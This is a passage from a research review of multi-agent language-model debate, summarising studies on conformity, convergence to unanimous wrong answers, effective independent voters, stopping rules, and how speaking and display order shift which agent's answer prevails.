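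Most of this agreement would have formed without any discussion. On a matched set of 280 pieces of code, asking the judges to look carefully again, without peers, raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, about 80% of the rise that the first round of debate produced. Showing the peers' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of that rise, and adding the reasons raised unanimity by another 4.3 points. Peers mattered more for the direction of the changes. In the full debate, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority that the judge had seen, and when Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones, 89.5% still did.

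Change also stops because, once all agents agree, none of them reads a different answer. An agent's own earlier answer probably also helps keep it from changing. Qian measured the probability that two open models gave to the option they held. Between a prompt with only the question and one that also contained the model's own stated answer, this probability rose from 45.9% to 93.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 77.7% to 98.7% for Inkling. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer at all, and later turns of the debate moved the probability by only a few points.

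Qian also found no more change in three-member debates, which lasted five turns, than in two-member debates, which lasted four. This is weaker evidence about length than it seems, because members of the longer debates had less opportunity on average to change their answers. They spoke fewer than two times each on average, while members of the two-member debates each spoke twice.

### Twelve rounds with peers and without

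Batra and colleagues ran much longer debates and compared them with reflection of the same length. Groups of three copies of the same model debated 2,400 questions for three rounds and a subset of 600 for twelve. The table shows the results over twelve rounds.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no change after round 1, debate | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Groups with no change after round 1, reflection | 80% | 14% | 67% |
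| Initially divided groups unanimous at round 12, debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Initially divided groups unanimous at round 12, reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

In debate, most groups had settled after one round, and nearly all the initially divided ones ended in agreement. Without peers, about two thirds of the divided groups were still divided after twelve rounds. The contrast is sharpest for Llama, whose agents kept changing their answers when left alone. Reading peers' responses therefore moved agents towards one another and also kept them from changing their answers again.

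Between rounds 6 and 11, the debates' results changed by only about half a percentage point, although the agents wrote about eight million tokens. Qwen agents' responses grew by an average of 224 characters as the debate went on, but became slightly shorter under reflection.

These results are hard to reconcile with Shu's second look, which made most panels unanimous without any peers. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Shu's judges chose between two verdicts on code that was mostly easy to judge, and Shu had the models always use their most likely wording. Batra and colleagues let the models choose their wording partly at random, and many of their questions had more than two options, so an agent could drift to a new answer in any round. Neither experiment tests this explanation, but how large an effect we attribute to peers clearly depends on how stable the agents are on their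 own.

The effect of debate also depends on the topic. For Qwen, debate raised unanimity by 37 points more than reflection did on moral trade-offs and by 34 points more on public policy. The difference was very small on harmful requests and clear moral norms, where the agents already agreed.

### Whose answer the group adopts

Batra and colleagues studied groups of three agents that started with a 2–1 split. After three rounds, debate had made these groups unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflection had. When a group became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma.

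A useful baseline for judging conformity in these figures is a group that adopts the first answer of one randomly chosen member, which would end on the majority's answer 67% of the time. Gemma groups ended on the majority's answer clearly more often than that. Qwen and Llama groups did so only a little more often, with margins of error that almost reach 67%. In about a quarter of cases, groups of those two models settled on the minority's answer or a new one.

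A 2–1 split is a weak test of majority pressure because only the lone agent faces two peers who agree with each other. Each of the other two has one peer on its side and one against. In Shu's panels of seven, a dissenter could face six opposing verdicts, and nearly all changes were toward the majority.

In two of the models, following the majority did not explain why groups went wrong. Qwen groups ended on the initial majority's answer equally often whether they finished right or wrong, and for Gemma the two rates differed by 2 percentage points. Llama groups ended on the initial majority's answer more often when they finished wrong (80%) than when they finished right (64%).

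### More errors without a dissenter

Three rounds of debate raised accuracy only slightly over a majority vote on the first answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen, by 1.2 points for Gemma, and from 77.3% to 77.8% for Llama, though the Llama gain could be chance. These figures cover only questions with a reference answer and readable responses from every agent. When Batra and colleagues counted unreadable responses as errors, the apparent gain was about three points, because most of those responses came before the debate began.

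The rate of unanimous wrong answers changed more. After three rounds, Qwen agents all agreed on the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions under reflection and 9.8% under debate, a difference of 3.1 points before rounding. For Llama, the rate was 11.8% under reflection and 19.2% under debate, a difference of 7.4 points. For Gemma, it was 3.6 points higher under debate. When the initial majority was wrong, the whole group ended on that wrong answer 76% of the time under debate for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

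Debate may not have created all those additional errors. If a group's majority is already wrong and the last dissenter gives in, the group's answer stays the same, but the error becomes unanimous. After debate, Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of their errors had no dissenting agent. Shu found the same pattern more clearly. Before the judges saw one another's verdicts, they made 24 majority errors, 16 of which had at least one dissenter. After three rounds, they made 22 errors, all unanimous.

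The loss of disagreement matters to anyone who uses it as a warning. Shu tested one such safeguard, which replaced one judge's vote with the result of running part of the code's test suite. Before debate, this corrected the majority's verdict on two pieces of code, but from round one onwards it changed no verdicts. Only two panels were still split 4–3 after round one, and none after round two, so replacing a single vote could almost never change the majority. A designer who wants an outside check would do better to apply it to the judges' first answers.

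Groups may agree on a wrong answer even more often after twelve rounds of debate, but the evidence is limited. Among initially divided Qwen groups, 40.0% agreed on a wrong answer after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 20.9% under reflection. In one of the other two models, the share was 56.8% with debate and 9.1% without it. In the other, it was 40.3% with debate and 18.9% without it. Each comparison includes only about 45 groups, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

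### How many voters a group is worth

A majority vote helps because different agents tend to make different mistakes. If they all fail on the same questions, a second and third vote add nothing. Batra and colleagues expressed this overlap as an effective number of independent voters.

Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between two agents' scores. With n agents, chance makes the group's average score vary by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times as much as one agent's score, where variation means variance. With m independent agents, the same factor would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which for three agents is

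m = 3/(1 + 2r).

The group is equivalent to three independent voters if the agents' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), and to one if the agents are always right or wrong together (r = 1). A correlation of 0.93 gives 3/2.86, or about 1.05 voters, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 3/1.6, or about 1.9.

The measured values were close to these. On initially divided questions, groups of three were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. These figures imply correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. Most of the loss came early, since three-round debates had already reduced the groups to the equivalent of 1.15 to 1.33 voters.

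Restricting the count to divided questions makes the agents look more independent than they usually are. On all questions with a reference answer, three agents were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters after three rounds of reflection, even though they had never read one another's responses, because the same questions are hard for copies of a model. Debate lowered the figure to 1.07 in every model, so some of the dependence measured after a debate was there before it began.

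A value near 1 also follows almost automatically from unanimity. If all three agents give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong together, however they came to agree. In the pencil debate, B and C might both have switched to 16 because A's remark about the two pupils was correct. The group would then count as a single voter, but it would have the right answer. A value near 1 is a reason not to treat three agreeing agents as three separate confirmations, but it doesn't show whether the exchange improved the answer. The reflection groups were more independent, but debate was more accurate than reflection for Llama, and the differences for the other two models were inconclusive.

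All three models are small, and there is little evidence on how debate length affects the strongest models. Qian's debates included GPT-5.6 Sol but lasted only a few turns. It ended on a different option in 5.5% of cases in two-member debates and 1.5% in three-member ones.

### Three and seven rounds on contested topics

Longer debates seem to bring positions only slightly closer on questions without a correct answer. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) ran debates of three and seven rounds on 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their views. Two copies of Llama-3.2-3B debated under a neutral moderator, one as an analyst who relies on evidence and the other as an ethicist who focuses on values.

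Reza turned each final statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the two lists were, where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, and the standard deviation across topics fell from 0.081 to 0.074. The rise of 0.012 is small for debates more than twice as long, at about a seventh of the standard deviation across topics, though Reza describes these changes as a deepening consensus.

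The scale is also hard to interpret. Two statements about the same topic share much of their vocabulary, so they can score high even when they disagree. Reza uses a debate about film critics as an example of a breakdown in consensus, yet the two agents' final similarity was 0.770. A score of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean 88% agreement.

Reza also published round-by-round movement for a few selected debates. In one about whether to abolish American airport security screening, the agents' statements moved by 0.248 in the first round, 0.159 in the second and 0.062 in the third. The distance between first and last statements was 0.355, less than the sum of the three steps, so some of the movement probably cancelled out. In the debate about film critics, the steps were 0.129, 0.113 and 0.130. Those agents kept moving at a steady rate but were slightly further apart after three rounds than after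 the first, so an agent that keeps revising its statement isn't necessarily being persuaded.

### Accuracy after more rounds

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of debate rounds from one to five. Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B debated whether the behaviour in each of about 2,600 short stories was acceptable in a given country. When they still disagreed at the end, a larger Gemma model chose the final answer.

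| Share correct | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3 | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |

The final accuracy barely changed, and with this many stories a difference of about one point could be due to chance. Individually, Gemma-2 gained a little from further rounds, while Llama-3 did worse than after one round, mainly because it got stuck in loops that didn't advance the discussion. The larger model probably helped keep the final accuracy steady, since it scored 79.2% on its own.

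Repeated reflection had a different effect from longer debate. When Ki and colleagues had each model reflect on its own answer once, twice and three times, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 68.9% for Llama-3 and from 72.5% to 74.6% for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 was still more accurate in debate than in reflection.

Other experiments mostly agree that accuracy levels off early. In Xu and colleagues' pilot, it leveled off by round four. *Reading the Room* (2026) found no significant difference with more rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit and a slight decline on a set of mathematics problems, which fits the fall from two to five rounds that Choi, Zhu and Li found in another paper. In the same benchmark, increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 53.4% to 56.6%. The idea of effective voters suggests that adding agents helps more than adding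 rounds because each new agent brings an independent first answer, while another round passes around answers the group already has.

Longer debates improve accuracy on some tasks. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tested agents that turn written descriptions of business problems into mathematical problems that a computer can solve. On one set, the first round of debate raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.3%. On a harder set of industrial problems, accuracy kept rising up to the third round, and the later rounds raised it from 71.0% to 74.0%. On simpler sets, further rounds could lower accuracy. The comparison varies only the number of rounds, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from peers and how much from trying again.

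Training may also change how much models gain from longer debates. *MADA-RL* (2026) trained small models on debates to propose answers or criticize them. Their accuracy fell significantly with fewer rounds, and by 5.2 points without any debate. Ordinary models may therefore level off early partly because they have little practice in using criticism.

### What stopping at consensus hides

Many protocols end a debate as soon as the agents agree. *ARLArena* (2026) describes one that stops when more than half of the agents give the same answer, even if those are their first answers. Under this rule, the pencil debate would have stopped at the first answers, because B and C both started with 15, and neither would have read A's remark about the two pupils. Tillmann describes another system, by Yin and colleagues, in which each agent leaves the debate once it has given the same answer twice.

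Such rules save much computation, but they make it hard to learn what additional rounds would do, partly because they tie the length of a debate to the difficulty of the question. Suppose the agents agree on the right answer to 60 easy questions after one round, while further rounds on 40 hard questions raise accuracy from 40% to 50%. The short debates are always right and the long ones are right only half the time, so additional rounds appear to lower accuracy even though they raised it.

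In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), about 24% of debates ended after one round and 37% ran for five or more. About 82% of the one-round debates reached the right answer, while the published shares imply that fewer than half of the debates that went past one round did. Those longer debates still produced 61% of all correct answers, and the paper treats length as a sign of trouble rather than its cause.

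Stopping a debate at its first agreement also makes it impossible to observe later reversals. Suppose that in each round half of the divided groups come to agree, while one in ten of the groups that had agreed splits again. If all groups start divided and keep debating, 78% are in agreement after three rounds, and the share levels off at about 83%. If each debate stops at its first agreement, the figures are 87.5% after three rounds and almost 100% after ten, because groups that would have split again are still counted as agreeing.

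Finally, a higher limit on rounds can't affect a debate that has already stopped. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), debates that stopped at consensus lasted 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average, depending on the subject. Raising the limit from three to ten would leave most of them unchanged, so the measured effect would be close to zero, whatever further debate would have done. A rule that stops at consensus would also have accepted 469 unanimous wrong answers, which the agents reached by round three on 23.9% of the 1,963 questions where they disagreed at first.

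Researchers can only count reversals if the agents keep debating after they agree. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) tests this with two agents that start from opposite assigned positions and decide whether a passage answers a search query. In 651 cases where the agents agreed in round one, the researchers made them continue to round five. They stayed in agreement in 96% of these cases, so the extra rounds would have changed few decisions. The extra rounds also didn't eliminate spurious consensus, which was 5.0% after the first round, 3.9% after the second, and 5.0% to 5.1% after that.

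*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar check. Groups of agents discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Between 86% and 96% of these groups reached full consensus, compared with 24% of human groups. When the researchers switched off early stopping and ran every discussion to the same length, the agents' consensus rate remained far above the human rate.

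In these tests, hidden reversals were too rare to explain the high rates of agreement. This is consistent with the debates of Batra and colleagues, in which most groups never changed again after round one. Opinions on a numerical scale could behave differently, because a weak pull towards the model's prior can add up over dozens of rounds.

Debates can also drop out of a comparison for other reasons. Shu had to discard 277 of 600 pieces of code after the first round, usually because one particular judge gave an unreadable response. Of the discarded cases, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 initial panels with the remaining ones would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. Researchers can avoid both kinds of bias by following the same questions through every round, running each debate to a fixed length, and then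 working out where a stopping rule would have ended it.

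## How speaking order changes who persuades whom

"Order" can mean two things in a debate. Speaking order is the order in which agents write their answers. Changing it can change the answers, because it determines what each agent has read before writing. Display order is the order in which a prompt lists existing answers. After a synchronous round, the program can list the answers in any order without changing them.

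If the pencil debate's program lists A's answer below those of B and C, only the display order changes. B and C may give A's remark about the two pupils more or less attention, but they can still read it. If A instead has to write after reading two peers that answered 15, it may never write 16. Only speaking order can keep an answer out of the debate in this way. Display order can also affect judges that read a finished debate.

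### One strong agent and two weak ones

Xu and colleagues built each three-agent team from two copies of a weaker model and one of a stronger model. The strong agent spoke either before both weak agents or after both. The researchers paired each of five weaker models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 3 Flash, for ten combinations. The 798 questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Answering alone, the weaker models averaged 41.3% accuracy and the stronger ones 62.3%.

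The researchers measured the strong agent's influence as the share of questions on which the group adopted its answer. They counted only questions on which the two models gave different answers when asked alone and the debate ended with one of those answers. These were about 45% of all questions.

| Questions | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
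|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 combinations of a model pair and a question set, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. On SuperGPQA, it lost most disagreements when it spoke last. Accuracy was higher in 30 of the 40 when the strong agent spoke first, and lower in 8.

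Accuracy changed much less than influence. A 21-point shift in influence on 45% of the questions changes the outcome of roughly 9% of all debates. Accuracy rose by a net 2.3 points, because in some of those debates the weak agents had the right answer and in others both sides were wrong.

Xu and colleagues found that speaking order affected influence most when the models were close in ability. The influence gained by speaking first shrank by about 0.39 points for each additional point in the accuracy gap between the stronger and weaker models, which averaged 21 points. By this estimate, a stronger model that leads by 10 points would gain about 25 points of influence from speaking first, and one that leads by 35 points would gain about 16. They found no such pattern for accuracy.

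The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first. A strong agent that speaks last has already read responses from two peers, which usually agree because they are copies of one model. A weak agent that speaks right after the strong one has read only one peer's response. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from facing a majority. Debates with the strong agent in the middle would help separate this effect from that of speaking first.

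Even in the worse order, the groups were about four points more accurate than the strong model alone. The weak agents may have helped, but the strong agent also answered four times instead of once. Without a reflection control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from its peers.

### How a right answer disappears

One SuperGPQA question was about keys, the small metal pieces that lock a wheel or gear to a shaft. The models had to identify what engineers base their choice on when they select a key's dimensions from the standards. When each model answered alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key.

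When the two weak agents spoke first, both chose the thickness. The strong agent then chose it too, and all three repeated it for the rest of the debate. None of them mentioned the diameter of the shaft. Anyone who read only the transcript would see three agents that had agreed from the start, with no sign of persuasion.

More rounds probably wouldn't have helped, because no agent was left to bring back the lost answer. In Xu and colleagues' pilot on 50 GPQA Diamond questions, the share of unanimous groups rose sharply in the first few rounds and had largely leveled off by round four. The pilot doesn't show each side's influence by round.

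### Making agents less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the strong agent's influence while keeping it in last place. They gave some agents personality prompts. Low-agreeableness prompts instructed agents to challenge flaws in their peers' reasoning and resist changing their answers without strong counter-evidence, while high-agreeableness prompts instructed them to accommodate others and lean towards compromise. The table compares each version with debates that used the same speaking order but no personality prompts.

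| Personality prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more | +12.6 | +0.8 |

Prompting the strong agent to be less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. In the debate about keys, the strong agent with this prompt kept its answer, the diameter of the shaft, and objected that thickness follows from the diameter. Both weak agents switched to that answer in the next round.

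The strong agent had the most influence when the weak agents were also told to be accommodating. It won more disagreements, but the group answered fewer questions correctly, so some of the weak agents' objections must have been useful.

An agent told to resist changing its answer can be expected to have more influence. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler prompt that named the trait without describing any behaviour, using one pair, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Making the strong agent less agreeable gave an accuracy of 74.2%, the highest of the eight personalities tested, but the same pair had scored 74.4% with no personality prompt. Designers who know which model is stronger can also let it speak first. This gave an average accuracy of 68.8%, slightly better than the 68.1% when a less agreeable strong agent spoke last.

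Prompting either side for high extraversion (confidence) or low extraversion (reserve) lowered that side's influence by 3 to 4 points. Perhaps any personality prompt that doesn't tell an agent to resist reduces its influence somewhat, but the experiment had no version with all traits neutral to test this. Extraverted agents wrote longer justifications than reserved ones but were no more influential. Padding made arguments much more persuasive in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, but Xu's agents were told to explain themselves very briefly, so even the longer justifications were probably short.

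### Moral verdicts, given at once or in turn

With exam questions, researchers can call one agent stronger than another. Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied speaking order in debates about personal quarrels, where no such ranking exists. They started with 3,272 Reddit posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 that had most divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the post's author, the other party, both or neither, or reply that more information was needed.

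In synchronous debates between two models, Claude and GPT immediately agreed on about two thirds of the quarrels, and each immediately agreed with Gemini on about half. The models differed greatly in how often they later changed their verdicts.

| Pair | Still divided after four rounds | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
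| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, so its debates tended to end with GPT's initial verdict. GPT initially blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini.

A model that often changes its verdict may still fail to reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of cases, more than any other model, but often without ever matching its opponent's. Its debates with the three main models ended without agreement 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 8% to 15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

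When the models spoke in turn, GPT went from the most stubborn to one of the most accommodating. If Claude spoke first and GPT second, almost 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round, compared with only about 40% when the order was reversed. Gemini agreed immediately about 90% of the time when it spoke second, whichever model it followed.

When all three models spoke in turn, almost every debate ended in agreement. The outcome depended on who spoke second as well as who spoke first. When GPT opened and Claude spoke last, the models ended up blaming the other party in more than 70% of the quarrels. This was GPT's favourite verdict, and the tilt towards it disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

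A model's first verdict in a debate can differ from the one it gives outside a debate. When prompted alone, with no mention of debate, Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of cases. In the first round of a synchronous debate, before it had received any other model's answer, it did so in about 51%. GPT and Claude shifted much less. The mention of a debate, or some other difference between the prompts, can evidently change a model's verdict before any exchange begins.

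### Inertia and conformity in one equation

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to estimate how much of this behaviour came from inertia and how much from conformity. It gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = b(v) + α·own(v) + γ₁·n₁(v) + γ₂·n₂(v).

Here b(v) is a baseline that combines the model's general preference for the verdict v with how well v suits the quarrel. The value of own(v) is 1 if the agent gave v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. The count n₁(v) is how often peers gave v in earlier rounds, and n₂(v) is how often they have already given it in the current round. In a synchronous debate, n₂ is always zero. The probability of choosing a verdict is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each verdict's score.

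| Estimate | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia, α | 2.12 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Conformity to earlier rounds, γ₁ | 0.26 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Conformity within the round, γ₂ | 2.22 | 0.03 | 1.65 |

Having given a verdict last time multiplies an agent's odds of giving it again by e^α, which is about 8.3 for GPT and 4.4 for Claude. Seeing a peer give a verdict in the same round multiplies the agent's odds of giving that verdict by about 9.2 for GPT, 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. GPT thus has both the strongest inertia and the strongest conformity, and the protocol determines which of them affects its verdict.

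A case with two verdicts and equal baselines makes the effect easier to see. Suppose an agent has blamed the poster and its opponent has blamed the other party. In round two of a synchronous debate, the agent's own verdict has a score of α and the opponent's has a score of γ₁. The probability of switching is

1/(1 + e^(α − γ₁)).

For GPT, α − γ₁ is 1.86, which gives 13%. For Claude it is 1.09, which gives 25%.

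When the agent speaks second in a sequential debate, its opponent has already repeated its verdict in the current round. If we leave out the earlier-round term, γ₂ replaces γ₁ in the formula. GPT's two scores are then almost equal, 2.12 against 2.22, and its probability of switching rises to 52%, while Claude's falls to 19%.

That fall comes entirely from leaving out the earlier-round term, which is small for GPT but not for Claude. The opponent also gave its verdict in the first round, so that verdict's full score is γ₁ + γ₂. The table shows results with and without the earlier-round term, and results for the first round, when the agent has no earlier verdict to repeat.

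| Probability of adopting the opponent's verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, round two | 13% | 25% | 26% |
| Speaking second in round two, γ₂ only | 52% | 19% | 65% |
| Speaking second in round two, γ₁ + γ₂ | 59% | 26% | 65% |
| Speaking second in round one | 90% | 51% | 84% |

With the full score, the protocol makes almost no difference to Claude. For GPT and Gemini, speaking second matters most in the first round, because they read a verdict before giving their own. Real debates had five verdicts and unequal baselines, but the first-round figures for GPT and Gemini resemble the near-90% rates of immediate agreement.

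The equation describes Claude less well. Claude's γ₂ is near zero, which means it should agree with GPT about equally often whether or not it has read GPT's verdict. But in the first round, the two agreed about 66% of the time when they answered simultaneously and only about 40% of the time when Claude spoke second. Claude seems to have moved away from the verdict it had just read. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a similar tendency, with an estimated γ₂ of −0.70, which means that a peer's verdict in the same round halves the odds that DeepSeek will choose that verdict.

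The estimates for later rounds are also less certain than those for the first, since most sequential debates had ended by then. Adding terms that let inertia and conformity reinforce each other improved the fit, so simply summing the two misses part of their combined effect. The models ranked in the same order with or without these terms.

Much of a model's inertia may come from judging a quarrel consistently, rather than from clinging to what it has written. The equation's baseline accounts for a tendency shared by all models to give a certain verdict on a quarrel, but not for one model's own tendency. If GPT has a settled view of a quarrel, it will give the same verdict twice even without remembering the first time, and the equation will count this as inertia. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model on its own about the same quarrels, GPT repeated its first verdict from the debate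 about 86% of the time, Claude about 75% and Gemini about 54%. The three models rank in the same order on α.

### Shared values and the goal of the debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested whether models that agree on a verdict also agree on the reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each response with up to five of 48 values, such as honest communication or child welfare. They measured the overlap between two responses as the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values across both lists. For example, two lists of five values with three in common contain seven distinct values, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

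The table covers synchronous debates that began with a disagreement.

| Pair | Debates that reached agreement, first to last round | Debates that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

Models that came to agree on a verdict also came to cite more of the same values. The increase is large given how imprecise the labels are. When a person labelled a sample of the same responses, the overlap with Gemini's labels was only 0.53. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy and boundaries, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited the values GPT had raised.

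This doesn't show that shared values produced the agreement. An agent that adopts a peer's verdict has to justify it, and it can reuse the justification in the peer's response. Batra and colleagues found that agents in debate often have their new answer before they start writing reasons for it. Another of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments also gives reason to doubt that shared values were the cause. When they told the models to emphasize empathy and understanding, the share of messages that appealed to that value rose from between 24% and 31% to between 38% and 49%, but the length of the debates and the rate of changed verdicts stayed about the same.

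Changing the goal of the debate had more effect than changing the values. The standard prompt put the correct verdict first and warned against switching only to reach consensus. One alternative gave consensus and correctness equal weight, and another told the models to focus on convincing their opponent. The table shows how often synchronous debates ended without agreement under each prompt.

| Pair | Standard prompt | Consensus equally important | Convince the opponent |
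|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

When instructed to win, the models changed their verdicts less often, and more debates went unresolved in every pair. When the prompt gave consensus equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT showed the largest increase but remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that this prompt didn't raise consensus rates, but their figures show fewer unresolved debates in both pairs that included GPT.

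The differences between protocols may also depend on which generation of models is tested. None of the three models reasons at length before answering. Each experiment ran only once, and the models' choice of words was partly random.

### When the last answer shown has the advantage

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten agents debate synchronously and varied only where the correct answers appeared in the list that each agent read. The groups were most accurate when the correct answers came last, which appears to contradict the advantage of speaking first.

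| Model | Logic puzzles, usual order | Logic puzzles, correct answers last | Geometry, usual order | Geometry, correct answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2% | 64.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 81.8% | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 90.4% | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 94.0% | 94.0% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The position of an answer can matter more than the number of agents that gave it. For three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They listed the correct ones first and added incorrect ones below them. Adding 20 incorrect answers reversed about half of the outcomes, even though the correct ones still outnumbered them two to one. Three questions are too few to say how often this would happen, but the same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-3B.

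Speaking first and being placed late can both be advantages. In Zhang's debates, the researchers arranged answers that were already written, so a late position could only change how much attention an answer got. In Xu's debates, the strong agent's first answer stood at the top of the history its peers read, where a preference for recent text would have worked against it. It still prevailed more often, so speaking first must have helped it more than any such preference hurt it.

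Display order can also matter in individual debates without affecting average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed order and a random one. Correct answers are about as likely to come early as late in both, so gains in some debates cancel out losses in others. This cancellation can't explain why Batra and colleagues found that moving a response within the prompt barely changed the model's preference. They used different models and fewer responses than Zhang's team, and the effect Zhang's team measured was already weak in several of the more capable models.

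Putting the correct answers last requires knowing which they are, so Zhang and colleagues instead put the most widely shared answer last. This usually helped a little, raising accuracy on the logic puzzles by 2.0 points for GPT-4o mini and 8.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. But for Qwen2.5-3B, a simple majority vote without debate was still more accurate, at 54.0% compared with 50.0%.

### Where order seems not to matter

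*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* found no clear effect of letting agents read messages from the current round. Three agents, two of them small models, forecast how 20 events would affect inflation. Their forecasts converged about as much when they saw only the current round's messages as when they saw only those from earlier rounds.

The study's measure of convergence could hide an effect because it compares the variance of the forecasts in the last round with the variance in the first. If agents read one another during the first round, their forecasts may already be close when they are first measured, and the measure misses that early convergence. In the moral debates and those of Xu and colleagues, speaking order had much of its effect in the first round.

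Convergence was much stronger in another version, where a judge model ranked the agents and higher-ranked ones tended to speak earlier. But the lowest-ranked agent also had to stay silent in the next round, so this isn't clear evidence for an effect of order either. The program shuffled the speaking order in the other versions, so the study never compared fixed orders.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) concludes that prior leanings matter more than turn order. It describes 4,400 simulations of networks of 18 to 42 agents, run on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. In each simulation, one or two agents spent ten rounds trying to persuade the others about a policy statement, such as that the government should tax carbon emissions. After every round, the researchers measured each listener's opinion from the probabilities the model gave to seven levels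 of agreement.

With a single persuader, opinions generally moved away from the model's prior and towards the persuader's position. With two persuaders on opposite sides, opinions ended much closer to the prior on average. Each post that a listener saw from either persuader predicted a small move towards that persuader's position. Over ten rounds, these moves would add up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Posts that other agents passed on had a much smaller effect in most models. The two opposed persuaders therefore seem to have largely offset each other, so the prior determined where opinions settled.

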